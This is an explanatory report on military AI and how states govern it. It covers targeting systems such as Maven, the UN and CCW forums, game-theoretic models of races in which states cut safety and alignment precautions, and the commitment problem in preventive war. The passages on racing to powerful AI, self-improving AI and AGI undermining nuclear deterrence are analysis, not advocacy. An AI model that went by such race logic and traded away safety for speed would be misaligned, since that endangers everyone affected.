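# Great-power competition and military AI on the multilateral security agenda

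## Military AI and the forums that discuss it

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use for any purpose, from scheduling truck repairs to picking out targets for air strikes. UN documents call it "artificial intelligence in the military domain". The United States, China and Russia compete for advantage in it, and all three take part in most of the forums where states discuss rules for its use. Those discussions started with autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. States have argued about them for more than ten years. Other military uses of AI have received serious attention only since 2023, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026).

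### What armed forces use AI for

The US military's Maven Smart System is a decision-support system, meaning software that analyses data and recommends targets or courses of action to a human commander. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon (the US defence department) started in 2017 to help analysts search drone footage, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026) outlines how it works. The software takes in data from more than 150 sources, including satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals. Image-recognition algorithms draw yellow boxes around possible targets and blue outlines around friendly forces and no-strike zones. Another component recommends a weapon for each target, and a commander picks from the options. Palantir, the US company that builds the system, says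 people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026).

Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days (about 340 a day) during the 2026 war with Iran, according to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer (quoted in Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Another senior official has put Maven's capacity at 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. Both officials work for the government that runs the programme, and neither number measures how often the recommendations were right. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war.

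Intelligence analysis overlaps with targeting, but much of it is reading and sorting. *Responsible by Design* (2025), the report of GC REAIM, an international expert commission launched by the Dutch government, gives the example of ChatBIT, a language model that gathers and processes intelligence. Researchers at the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science built it on Llama, a model from the US company Meta.

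Many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine carry software that takes control for the last 500 metres of an attack, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). Russia's V2U drone can target even after losing contact with its operator. A narrower kind of autonomy has been in use since the 1980s, with more than 40 states deploying ship-mounted guns that detect and destroy incoming missiles on their own. Few people worried about these guns, because a missile closing on a warship is easy to identify and carries no civilians.

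For cyber operations, GC REAIM cites Panoptic Junction, a US Army tool that looks for malicious traffic on networks. Britain's defence laboratory is developing "cyber agents" to detect attacks on military platforms, respond to them and recover from them without waiting for a person. AI can also strengthen attacks on networks, as Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues (2025) point out in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute.

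Logistics probably deserves more attention than it gets. The US Army uses AI to predict when equipment will wear out so that crews can service it before it fails. Stanley described supply chains as the Pentagon's next problem, because it has become good at tactical uses of AI but does not yet know whether its supplies could sustain the pace of the Iran strikes for months.

Nuclear early warning is the hardest use of military AI for outsiders to describe. The head of US Strategic Command, which controls American nuclear forces, says AI can flag signs of change long before a human analyst spots them but will not replace humans for key decisions, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Stratcom Commander*. Rhombus Power, a US firm, tracks North Korean missile launches for an unnamed government client. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, a critical essay, reports that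 the firm's software made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 were accurate. That leaves some 7,000 errors, though the count does not separate missile warnings from other forecasts. Persi Paoli and colleagues concede that secrecy makes any detailed discussion of AI in nuclear command partly speculative.

As of 2025, GC REAIM knew of no AI system in regular use for higher-level decisions, such as whether to start or end a war.

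### Why AI is harder to count than missiles

AI fits badly into the traditional model of arms control, which developed around physical objects. A missile, for example, does one job, a government owns it, and a satellite or an inspector can often count it.

One difficulty is that AI is general-purpose. According to a Pentagon official quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026), Maven alone has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. Britain's defence ministry uses AI to check applicants' medical records. A ban on "military AI" would therefore cover recruitment software, while a rule limited to weapons would miss Maven, which is not itself a weapon. Many states have told the UN secretary-general that rules should apply to uses of AI, not the technology itself. This seems right, but the drawback is that outsiders can rarely see how an army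 uses its software.

States also disagree about what "military" covers. In some countries the armed forces police borders, fight organised crime and deliver medicine after disasters, while in others they do little besides prepare for war. Persi Paoli and colleagues think these differences need not obstruct international rules. That is plausible for general principles, but less so for any agreement that must list the systems it covers.

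Governments sign treaties, but companies with mostly civilian customers build much of the technology those treaties would regulate, and a company can add or withdraw a military capability by changing a contract. Google was Project Maven's original AI contractor and let the contract lapse after more than 3,000 employees signed a protest letter in 2018. Palantir later took its place. By early 2026, officers could query Maven in ordinary English through Claude, a language model from the US company Anthropic, but the Pentagon was ending that arrangement after Anthropic demanded that nobody use its model for fully automated strikes or for tracking US citizens. Google, which has since dropped its own restrictions, was a candidate to supply the replacement, along with OpenAI and xAI.

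AI models are also easy to copy. Meta publishes Llama's weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned, so the Chinese researchers behind ChatBIT could start from an American model without asking permission. Meta cannot recall the copies. Autonomous weapons are spreading in a similar way. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for rules on AI, warns that individuals and criminal groups can easily buy or build them.

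A copied model, however, does not come with an army's data, sensors or trained staff, and it needs hardware to run on. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, calls computing power one of the department's biggest challenges, because the department cannot train models on secret data in commercial data centres. Chips and data centres are physical and expensive, so an inspector has a better chance of counting them than of counting software.

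For software, it is not obvious what unit to count. The Pentagon has more than 685 AI projects tied to weapons, but a project can be anything from a trial to a fleet. Its 2026 budget includes $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy, but $9.4 billion of that is for uncrewed aircraft and only $1.2 billion is for supporting software, so the total mostly reflects spending on vehicles. Even the number of people who use Maven is unclear. Tom's Hardware reported more than 20,000 active users in March 2026, whereas Mazol said there were about 50,000 in January and over 100,000 by September. The gap may be due to old data or different definitions of a user.

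Even a full inventory would leave many questions unanswered. A drone can look the same from outside with or without software that guides it to its target, and a software update can change what it does overnight. Performance also depends on the environment, so a system that passes its tests in a desert may fail in snow.

### Where states discuss it

No single body has charge of military AI. These are the main forums.

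| Forum | Who takes part | How it decides | Do its results bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly and its First Committee, which handles disarmament and international security | All 193 UN member states | Majority vote, or two-thirds in the Assembly on important questions | No; resolutions on these subjects are recommendations |
| UN Security Council | Five permanent members and ten elected ones | Nine votes in favour and no veto from a permanent member | Its decisions can bind all UN members, but its meetings on AI have been debates without decisions |
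| UN Disarmament Commission | All 193 UN member states | Consensus | No; it makes recommendations |
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) | The 128 states that have joined | Consensus | A new protocol would bind the states that accept it; reports of expert meetings do not bind |
| Summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) | Governments, with companies, researchers and civil society | No vote; each government chooses whether to endorse the outcome | No |
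| Bilateral talks | Two governments | Both must agree | A treaty binds; a joint statement usually does not |

The CCW is a treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately, and since 2017 it has had an expert group on autonomous weapons. The Disarmament Commission has an agenda item on emerging technologies in general. The Netherlands and South Korea started the REAIM summits in 2023 to cover military AI beyond weapons.

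The UN deals with civilian AI separately. Its new scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance both exclude military uses. This keeps the hardest security disputes out of the civilian talks, but it suits a general-purpose technology poorly, because a language model used by both a hospital and a military targeting cell falls under two separate sets of talks.

### Votes, consensus and kinds of agreement

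Under majority voting, a text can pass over a state's objections. This happens routinely in the First Committee, which put 49 of the 63 texts it adopted in 2025 to a recorded vote, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The Assembly's resolution on military AI that year passed by 167 votes to 5, with the United States and Russia voting against. Such a vote shows how much support a text has and can set up meetings or reports, but it does not oblige the losing side to change its weapons programmes.

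Under consensus, a text passes only if no participating state objects, so drafters tend to write for the most reluctant state. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) makes this point about the CCW, whose members agreed in November 2026 to two more years of work on autonomous weapons without committing to binding rules. The argument for tolerating the consensus rule is that the states that build the weapons take part and have accepted any outcome. Bruun and colleagues report that in 2025 most states still regarded the CCW as the best forum for autonomous weapons, even though the General Assembly is more inclusive and no single state can block it.

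A third option is for willing states to write a treaty outside the UN, as they did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty.

A binding treaty creates duties under international law for the states that ratify it. Enforcement may be weak, but if a state breaks the treaty, the other parties have a legal basis for complaint. A voluntary declaration is a public promise without legal force. One example is the 2023 US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, whose contents the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* describes as voluntary guidelines. States can agree on a declaration more quickly than a treaty because it needs no ratification, but a new government can also drop it quickly.

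A confidence-building measure is a step, such as a hotline or advance notice of an exercise, that reduces mistrust without limiting weapons. Governments devised such measures during the Cold War to avoid wars that neither side wanted. The label describes a measure's purpose rather than its legal status, so it can overlap with other categories. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, for example, counts the Political Declaration as a confidence-building measure. The same article cites the November 2024 understanding between presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping as evidence that the United States and China share an interest in avoiding accidental war. Shanahan (2025) recounts in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that the two leaders agreed that AI must never replace human judgment in launching nuclear weapons.

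### What the main competitors seek

The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 sets the goal of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" and urges the armed forces to adopt AI aggressively. The United States opposes global governance of AI, a position its representative repeated at the Security Council in September 2026.

China wants more influence over the rules. It has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization and is helping developing countries build their own AI. At the same Security Council meeting, it called for limits and close cooperation, and its ambassador accused certain major powers of trying to keep their technological superiority through monopoly, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026).

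Russia wants wide access to AI technology and fewer limits on building weapons with it. In November 2026, it won a vote in another General Assembly committee for a resolution that opposes AI monopolies but does not cover military use. In Geneva that same month, it was among the states that opposed binding rules on autonomous weapons.

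## How rivalry rewards states for rushing

A government may want well-tested military AI and still rush it into service because it fears what a rival could do with a head start. Similar fears drove competition over battleships and hydrogen bombs, which is why much of the theory about such races predates AI.

### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, one state's steps to protect itself make others less secure, and they respond in kind. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) traces the problem to the lack of a world government that could enforce promises. A householder can bar the windows without threatening the neighbours, but states can rarely arm themselves without threatening other states. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open. The same navy could seize Germany's colonies and cut off its trade, so Germany had reason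 to fear it whatever Britain intended. When Germany built its own fleet, Britain believed the fleet could only be meant for use against Britain.

Governments make this worse when they assume that rivals can see their good intentions. A government that knows its weapons are defensive, and thinks its rival knows this too, tends to see the rival's build-up as proof of aggression. In 1949, US Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the Senate that any country claiming to be a target of the NATO treaty should remember the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when nobody pursues them. Jervis thinks British leaders made the opposite mistake in the 1930s, when they were so alert to the security dilemma that they took Hitler for an insecure leader with limited grievances.

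According to the abstract of *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, the dilemma eases when defence has the advantage over attack and when defensive forces look different from offensive ones. Military AI makes the second condition hard to meet, because the same targeting software can serve an army defending its own border or one crossing another state's.

### Two games with different lessons for diplomacy

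Suppose two states each choose between caution (test a system thoroughly and field it later) and haste. Whether they can both end up cautious depends on how they rank the possible outcomes. The table gives two rankings as illustrative scores, where higher is better.

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both are cautious | 3 each | 4 each |
| One rushes, the other is cautious | 4 for the rusher, 0 for the cautious state | 3 for the rusher, 0 for the cautious state |
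| Both rush | 1 each | 1 each |

A Dutch minister has called military AI a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each state does better by rushing, whatever its rival does. If its rival is cautious, a state scores 4 by rushing and 3 by holding back, and if its rival rushes, it scores 1 by rushing and 0 by holding back. Both states therefore rush and score 1, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get if both held back. Trust does not help, because a state that was certain of its rival's caution would still rush.

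The assurance game is also called the stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if nobody runs off after a rabbit. Both states prefer mutual caution to any other outcome, and a state rushes only out of fear. If a state thinks its rival will be cautious with probability p, its average payoff is 4p from caution and 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p, from haste. Caution is therefore better when p is above 50%. If each state thinks the other is 60% likely to be cautious, both will hold back. If each thinks the likelihood is 40%, both will rush, and each will feel that its suspicion was justified.

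If the competition over military AI is an assurance game, diplomats mainly need to change what each side believes about the other. Notification and transparency are meant to do this. In a prisoner's dilemma, diplomats need to change the payoffs, for example by making secret rushes easy to detect and penalizing them. Repetition can also help. A state that rushes gains 1 point in that round, but loses 2 points in every later round if its rival responds by always rushing. With the scores above, that threat is enough to keep both sides cautious as long as the chance of another round is always at least one in three. The threat works only if each side can see what the other is doing and no single round settles the contest permanently.

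Jervis thinks the fear of being the only cautious state is the main driver of the security dilemma. The assurance game shows why. If the lone cautious state scored 0.5 instead of 0, caution would be the better choice once p, the chance that the other state is cautious, passed 33%. If it scored −2, the threshold would be 75%. American officials disagreed about how bad this outcome would be when they debated the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States could survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought it would almost certainly mean catastrophe.

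It's hard to tell which game states are in, partly because officials often leave out the outcome that would settle it. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memo about whether to build a railway towards Seistan, a region on the border between Persia and Afghanistan, in competition with Russia. The memo covers what would happen if Britain built alone, if Russia built alone and if both built, but not if neither did, so the case for building looks overwhelming. Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, reasoned similarly in January 2026 when he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", as quoted in Arbel and Tokson's *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (2026). (Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend.) Hegseth compared American haste with American delay, but did not consider a world in which China slows down too. The two games differ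 in whether a government would prefer that world to racing ahead alone.

### A model of a race with degrees of safety

The two games treat caution as a yes-or-no choice, but *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) treats it as a matter of degree. The paper models teams competing to build the first very powerful AI, but the teams could just as well be states.

Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ. Each team then picks a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not care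 which team succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Now suppose that all capabilities are public and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by an amount Δ. The leader wants as much safety as it can afford without losing. If it chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, because that is the chance that its hurried project works. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up therefore stays back as long as

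s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ / e.

The leader picks the highest safety level that meets this condition, so its safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the race ends in disaster 80% of the time. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety doubles to 0.4 and the risk of disaster drops to 60%. At an enmity of 0.2 or less, the leader could take every precaution with the same lead. The leader cuts safety because the runner-up could overtake, even if it never does.

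Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information can raise the risk. For two teams with enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2, their formulas give a disaster risk of zero if neither team knows any capability, even its own, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if both capabilities are public. A team that knows neither capability has an even chance of winning without cutting safety, so cutting it mostly endangers victories the team would have had anyway. A team that knows only its own capability cuts safety when it is weak, so the winner is reckless only if both teams are weak. When capabilities are public, the leader cuts safety whenever the runner-up is close, which happens more often than both teams being weak.

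Public information can also lower the risk. With enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 0.5, the risk falls from 78% when each team knows only its own capability to 67% when all capabilities are public. The risk is still lowest, at 50%, when no team knows any capability, including its own.

Extra teams usually increase the risk. In the first example, going from two teams to five raises it from zero to 60% when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. But extra teams can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, because a weak, reckless team is then less likely to win.

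The model is too simple for these percentages to serve as forecasts. It has one prize, one winner and one chance of disaster, and the highest score always wins. Military AI mostly arrives as a long series of software updates, any of which could fail, on either side. The direction of the effects is more useful than their size, and in the model a narrow lead raises the risk of disaster and hostility raises it further.

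### When better information makes a race safer

The assumption that the highest score always wins turns out to matter a lot. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of the earlier model, with two states instead of several teams, but added luck. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, the first state wins with probability

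e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)).

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.72, and m is "decisiveness", or how reliably a small advantage turns into victory. When m is 0, each state has an even chance of winning. With a net advantage of 0.2, a state wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 77% if m is 6 and 98% if m is 20.

More decisive races are generally more dangerous, because each precaution a state gives up adds more to its chance of winning. Decisiveness also determines whether information makes a race safer. States that learn about each other may discover that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and cut corners on safety. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with high enmity, public information is safer than private information until m, the measure of decisiveness, reaches about 6, and more dangerous after that. Armstrong and colleagues had in effect studied the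 extreme case in which m is infinite.

A third result, which fits military AI rather well, is that both states take fewer precautions if the loser's tests and deployments can also cause a disaster. Precautions slow down the state that takes them, and its rival's carelessness can still cause a disaster.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with Cold War cases. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", apparently hoping the United States would give up. The US Air Force already believed the Soviets were far ahead, and the United States started a rapid build-up. When the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 it had over 1,000. Soviet capabilities were secret, so fear of being behind drove the race. Sputnik, the first satellite, had a similar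 effect for a different reason. Its launch in October 1957 publicly showed that the two countries were close, and the United States rushed to launch its own within four months.

I would not put much weight on these cases as tests, because there is only one for each combination of gap size (large or small) and information (public or private), but they show that what each half of the theory describes can happen. The atomic bomb is probably the better example of decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries still published important results. As the estimates narrowed, the American programme became secret and grew to 0.4% of US GDP by 1944. It went ahead with the first test although the physicist Edward Teller still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

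### What the United States and China are doing

The best public evidence of haste comes from the United States. The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, set out a new AI strategy in a January 2026 memo subtitled "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". The memo describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins", according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. It sets up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI. That presumably includes testing rules that exist only as department policy. This is close to what the models predict, in that a state treats its own precautions as a handicap in the race. The memo doesn't show how many precautions the board has waived.

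China's position is less clear. Its army's researchers built ChatBIT, and some Chinese scholars have written about a battlefield "singularity", the point at which combat becomes too fast for human decisions. This shows real interest in military AI, but not necessarily in a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find that China's public statements and behavior do not obviously suggest that it is trying to build superintelligence first. They also point out that neither country has the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. The United States has loosened its export rules so that the American chipmaker Nvidia can ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

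Public behaviour is weak evidence about a programme that a government would want to hide, as the Soviet missile case shows, but it is still some evidence. If China were in an all-out race, at least some of the spending and political mobilisation would probably be visible.

### How much a lead is worth

President Trump says the United States is ahead of China by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He said this after a 2026 summit where the two countries agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents. He added that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that a country in the lead has no reason to open up its work to the other.

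Other measures also suggest an American lead, though less precisely. *AI and Arms Races*, from the US think tank CEPA, gives mixed indicators that on the whole favour the United States, including a private sector with twice as many AI researchers. It mainly warns that there are so many statistics that a careful selection can support almost any story. Law professors Arbel and Tokson think much of the American lead used to rest on computing power, meaning access to chips and data, and the money to train the largest models. They expect hardware, industrial capacity and electricity to limit future progress, and China may have advantages in those areas.

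If safety depends on how large a state's lead is relative to the enmity between rivals, a leader with a comfortable margin should be able to put more effort into safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner made the same argument in 2024, when he urged the United States to race ahead partly so that it could later "cash in" some of its lead for work on safety. Trump draws the opposite conclusion from the same premise, treating the lead as a reason not to slow down.

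One way to reconcile this with the model is that enmity could be so high that even a year's lead is too little. I think it's more likely that the administration puts the chance of a disaster much lower than the model assumes, in which case precautions would seem to slow it down for no benefit. Rendall and colleagues say the administration has shown little concern for whether a superintelligent system would be properly aligned. The model assumes that every team understands the danger and accepts some of it in exchange for speed, but a team that doesn't believe in the danger will cut safety however large its lead is.

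Leads in AI may also be short-lived. Arbel and Tokson give the example of o1, a model that OpenAI released in September 2024 and that worked through problems step by step before answering. OpenAI said little about its methods, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1. Arbel and Tokson conclude that AI competition has no finish line, and that a state could make its lead permanent only by conquering or crippling its rival.

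They concede that some leads last. A few firms and countries have stayed ahead for decades in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines, where progress depends on factories and know-how that are hard to copy. An AI system that could improve itself might also turn a small lead into a large one, although they expect diminishing returns.

Whether rivalry rewards rushing depends mainly on how decisive a lead would be. If rivals copy each advance within months, the competition resembles the repeated game in which threats can keep both sides cautious, and sharing information probably makes it safer. If the first state to reach some threshold wins for good, the model of Armstrong and colleagues is more accurate. Leaders who believe a lead would be decisive will act as if it is. In 2017, Russian President Vladimir Putin said that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Such beliefs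 can also give a trailing state reasons to start a preventive war.

### Whether this is an arms race

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, argues that military AI competition is not an arms race, at least in the strict sense. He uses a definition that the political scientist Michael Wallace published in 1979. In an arms race, two or more states of roughly comparable strength increase their military spending abnormally fast, in response to each other rather than for domestic reasons. Military spending normally grows by 4 to 5% a year after inflation, but in an arms race its growth exceeds 10% and can reach 25%.

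The United States and China meet the conditions about rivalry and comparable strength but, in Scharre's view, not the one about spending. An outside estimate put US defence research on AI at $5 billion in fiscal 2020, about 0.7% of the defence budget. Scharre later told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that the share was roughly 1%, and described an "adoption competition" over which armed forces can make good use of AI.

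More recent figures are inconclusive. The Pentagon's 2026 budget for AI and autonomy is $13.4 billion, 2.7 times the 2020 estimate, or growth of almost 18% a year before inflation. That rate would seem to pass Wallace's test, but the two totals were never meant to be compared. Most of the 2026 budget is for uncrewed aircraft, and the remaining $4 billion is less than the 2020 figure. Wallace's threshold also applies to military spending as a whole. China publishes no comparable breakdown, so nobody can run the test properly for both sides.

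The obvious reply is that spending is the wrong thing to measure. Emery-Xu and colleagues distinguish quantitative arms races, in which states build more of the same weapons, from qualitative ones, in which they compete to develop new ones. Wallace's definition suits battleships and missiles, but a state could gain a great deal from better targeting software without a visible rise in its defence budget, especially when private companies pay for most of the research. Scharre counts the private money as evidence against an arms race, since most of it does not go into weapons. I find this unconvincing now that the Pentagon runs commercial language models inside Maven, because a company's spending on a better general-purpose model can also improve military capability.

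Still, a race to build better weapons can also show up in budgets. The atomic bomb programme took 0.4% of US GDP at its peak, whereas $13.4 billion is about 0.04% of a roughly $30 trillion economy.

The disagreement is narrower than the word "debunking" suggests, because Scharre accepts that states are in a security dilemma over military AI. Scharre worries that armed forces will automate more and more decisions to keep up with each other's speed, and that they will field systems before testing them properly, in a "race to the bottom" on safety. In a 2019 assessment for Congress, the research organisation RAND found that the Pentagon's testing was "nowhere close" to ensuring that AI applications would be safe and perform well.

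Commanders want weapons that work, which gives armed forces their own reason to be careful. A targeting system that misidentifies friendly troops is a worse weapon, so some testing improves military performance. The race models miss this because they treat safety purely as a handicap. Scharre argues that armies skip tests anyway. Under schedule pressure, the US military ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem while developing the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. The same problem later caused a crash that killed 19 service members.

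The Osprey's managers were hurrying to meet a funding deadline, though, and no foreign rival was involved. The case shows that armed forces will trade safety for speed, but not that rivalry makes them do it. It also suggests that they would still rush if the competition with China ended.

For policy, I think the source of the danger matters more than whether the competition is called an arms race. Spending limits could slow a classic arms race but would do little about AI. If the danger comes from poor testing, a state can reduce part of it alone by testing its own systems better.

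### Whether talk of a race feeds the race

Arbel and Tokson think the people who announce the race help create it. They call it a "hyperstition", a belief that comes true because people act on it. One government says it is in a race and speeds up. Its rival sees this as a threat and speeds up too, which the first government takes as evidence that it was right. Jervis described the same mechanism in 1978 using the stag hunt. A hunter who says the others might run off makes them more likely to do so, because they now expect him to leave first.

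In the assurance game, race talk lowers p, the probability each side assigns to the other being cautious. If each side puts that probability at 55%, a few aggressive speeches could lead both to rush. In a prisoner's dilemma the talk would make no difference, since both sides would rush anyway. So rhetoric can cause the race only if mutual caution is the outcome both governments most want.

Much of the American talk about a race with China is meant for a domestic audience. US politicians and industry groups have cited the race when arguing for light regulation, including a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that "US-associated actors" have constructed and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing towards superintelligence. Some of them probably believe it, and others may be exaggerating. Chinese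 officials hear the speeches too, and cannot easily tell which speakers are sincere.

Khrushchev's boast about missiles probably helped to speed up a rival, but there is less evidence that talk has had this effect with AI. American officials have spoken of a race for years, yet Rendall and colleagues see no clear sign that China has joined one for superintelligence. They warn that China may feel compelled to race in the future if the idea takes hold. The American and Chinese governments also agreed on an incident channel at the same summit where Trump ruled out slowing down. This suggests that rhetoric has not yet done all the damage its critics fear, or perhaps that Chinese leaders discount it.

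Scharre wants officials to stop claiming there is an AI arms race, because such claims could encourage other states to skimp on testing. This seems sensible and has almost no downside. It would not remove the security dilemma, because China can see Maven at work in Iran whatever American officials say.

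## How uncertainty about AI progress can lead to conflict

A state that expects a rival's AI to leave it much weaker may start a preventive war while it still has a good chance of winning. Whether its fear is justified depends on how fast AI will advance, how much military advantage it will bring and how far ahead the rival is. Governments know little about any of these, and a mistake about one can lead to war even if they are right about the others.

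### Speed, advantage and lead

Most forecasts of AI progress concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as a competent human. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 AI experts gave a 50% chance that AI could outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Rendall and colleagues, who cite the survey, report that expected timelines have since shortened quickly. Many people now expect AGI within ten years, and a few say it has already arrived. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) treats forecasts of superintelligence as early as 2027 as credible. A defence ministry has two decades or almost no time to build countermeasures, depending on whether it plans for 2047 or 2027.

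Forecasters also disagree about how much AI would then speed up technological progress. AI that can do AI research might build a better version of itself, which would then do the same. More than half of the people surveyed in 2023 thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement, manufacturing and training before they have any practical effect.

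Two chapters of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) reach nearly opposite conclusions about military advantage. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, warns that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it thought a rival's AI would soon neutralise its nuclear deterrent. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AGI could do this. He argues that a nuclear-armed state can disconnect its launch systems from outside networks and, if a rival builds an excellent missile defence, smuggle small bombs into the rival's cities, much as traffickers smuggle drugs. A disarming first strike would also need an enormous number of things to go right on the first attempt, with no chance to test the whole plan. Nuclear weapons make North Korea quite secure against invasion despite its minuscule economy, and Fearon expects such weapons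 to continue to deter a state with AGI.

Fearon accepts that AGI could weaken today's nuclear forces, and that the arms racing needed to restore them would be dangerous in itself. Even if Fearon is right about the technology, a government could believe the opposite. Rendall and colleagues point out that an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

Estimates of the American lead over China in AI range from a few months, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (Wildeford and Delaney, 2025), to a year and a half, which is President Trump's figure. Outsiders have misjudged the gap before. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them, according to a Cipher Brief article that Arnold quotes. DeepSeek had needed much less infrastructure than American companies and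 partly credited better algorithms, so an analyst who counted chips would have underestimated it.

Uncertainty about who leads in AI can also make both sides overconfident. If one state has secretly broken into the other's military networks, each may enter a confrontation expecting to win. Slantchev (2014), in *Rationalist Theories of War*, calls this mutual optimism and lists it as a cause of war separate from large shifts in power.

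### The commitment problem

War destroys things that both sides value, so there is usually a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, gives essentially two reasons why rational leaders sometimes fail to reach one. The first is that each side knows its own strength and resolve better than its opponent does and has an incentive to misrepresent them. The second is the commitment problem, in which a state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to exploit its strength later. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both explanations to a race for superintelligence and treats the commitment problem as the more serious.

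Suppose states A and B dispute something worth 1, and the winner of a war would take all of it. A would win a war today with probability 0.6, but B is developing AI that will cut A's chance to 0.3. Whoever wins, each side would lose 0.1 from the fighting. The two states will bargain only after the shift in power.

If A fights now, it can expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. If A waits, B could expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from a war, so B will concede at most 0.4 in negotiations. A therefore does better by attacking now.

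Both states could do better than this. War now is worth only 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B, so B would willingly promise A a permanent share of 0.6 and keep 0.4. A would accept if it believed the promise. But once the AI works, B could get 0.6 by fighting, so it would have a strong incentive to demand new terms. This problem remains even if B is sincere when it makes the promise and A knows it.

More generally, A prefers war now if its chance of winning will fall by more than the combined cost of the war. Here the fall is 0.3 and the combined cost is 0.2.

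A real government would not be sure that the shift was coming. Let q be the probability that A gives it. Without a shift, A would still win with probability 0.6, and B would concede up to 0.7. The best A can hope for by waiting is

0.4q + 0.7(1 − q) = 0.7 − 0.3q.

This falls below 0.5, the value of war now, once q exceeds two-thirds. Forecasts of AGI span two decades, so few governments could justifiably be that sure, and uncertainty about speed therefore seems to favour peace.

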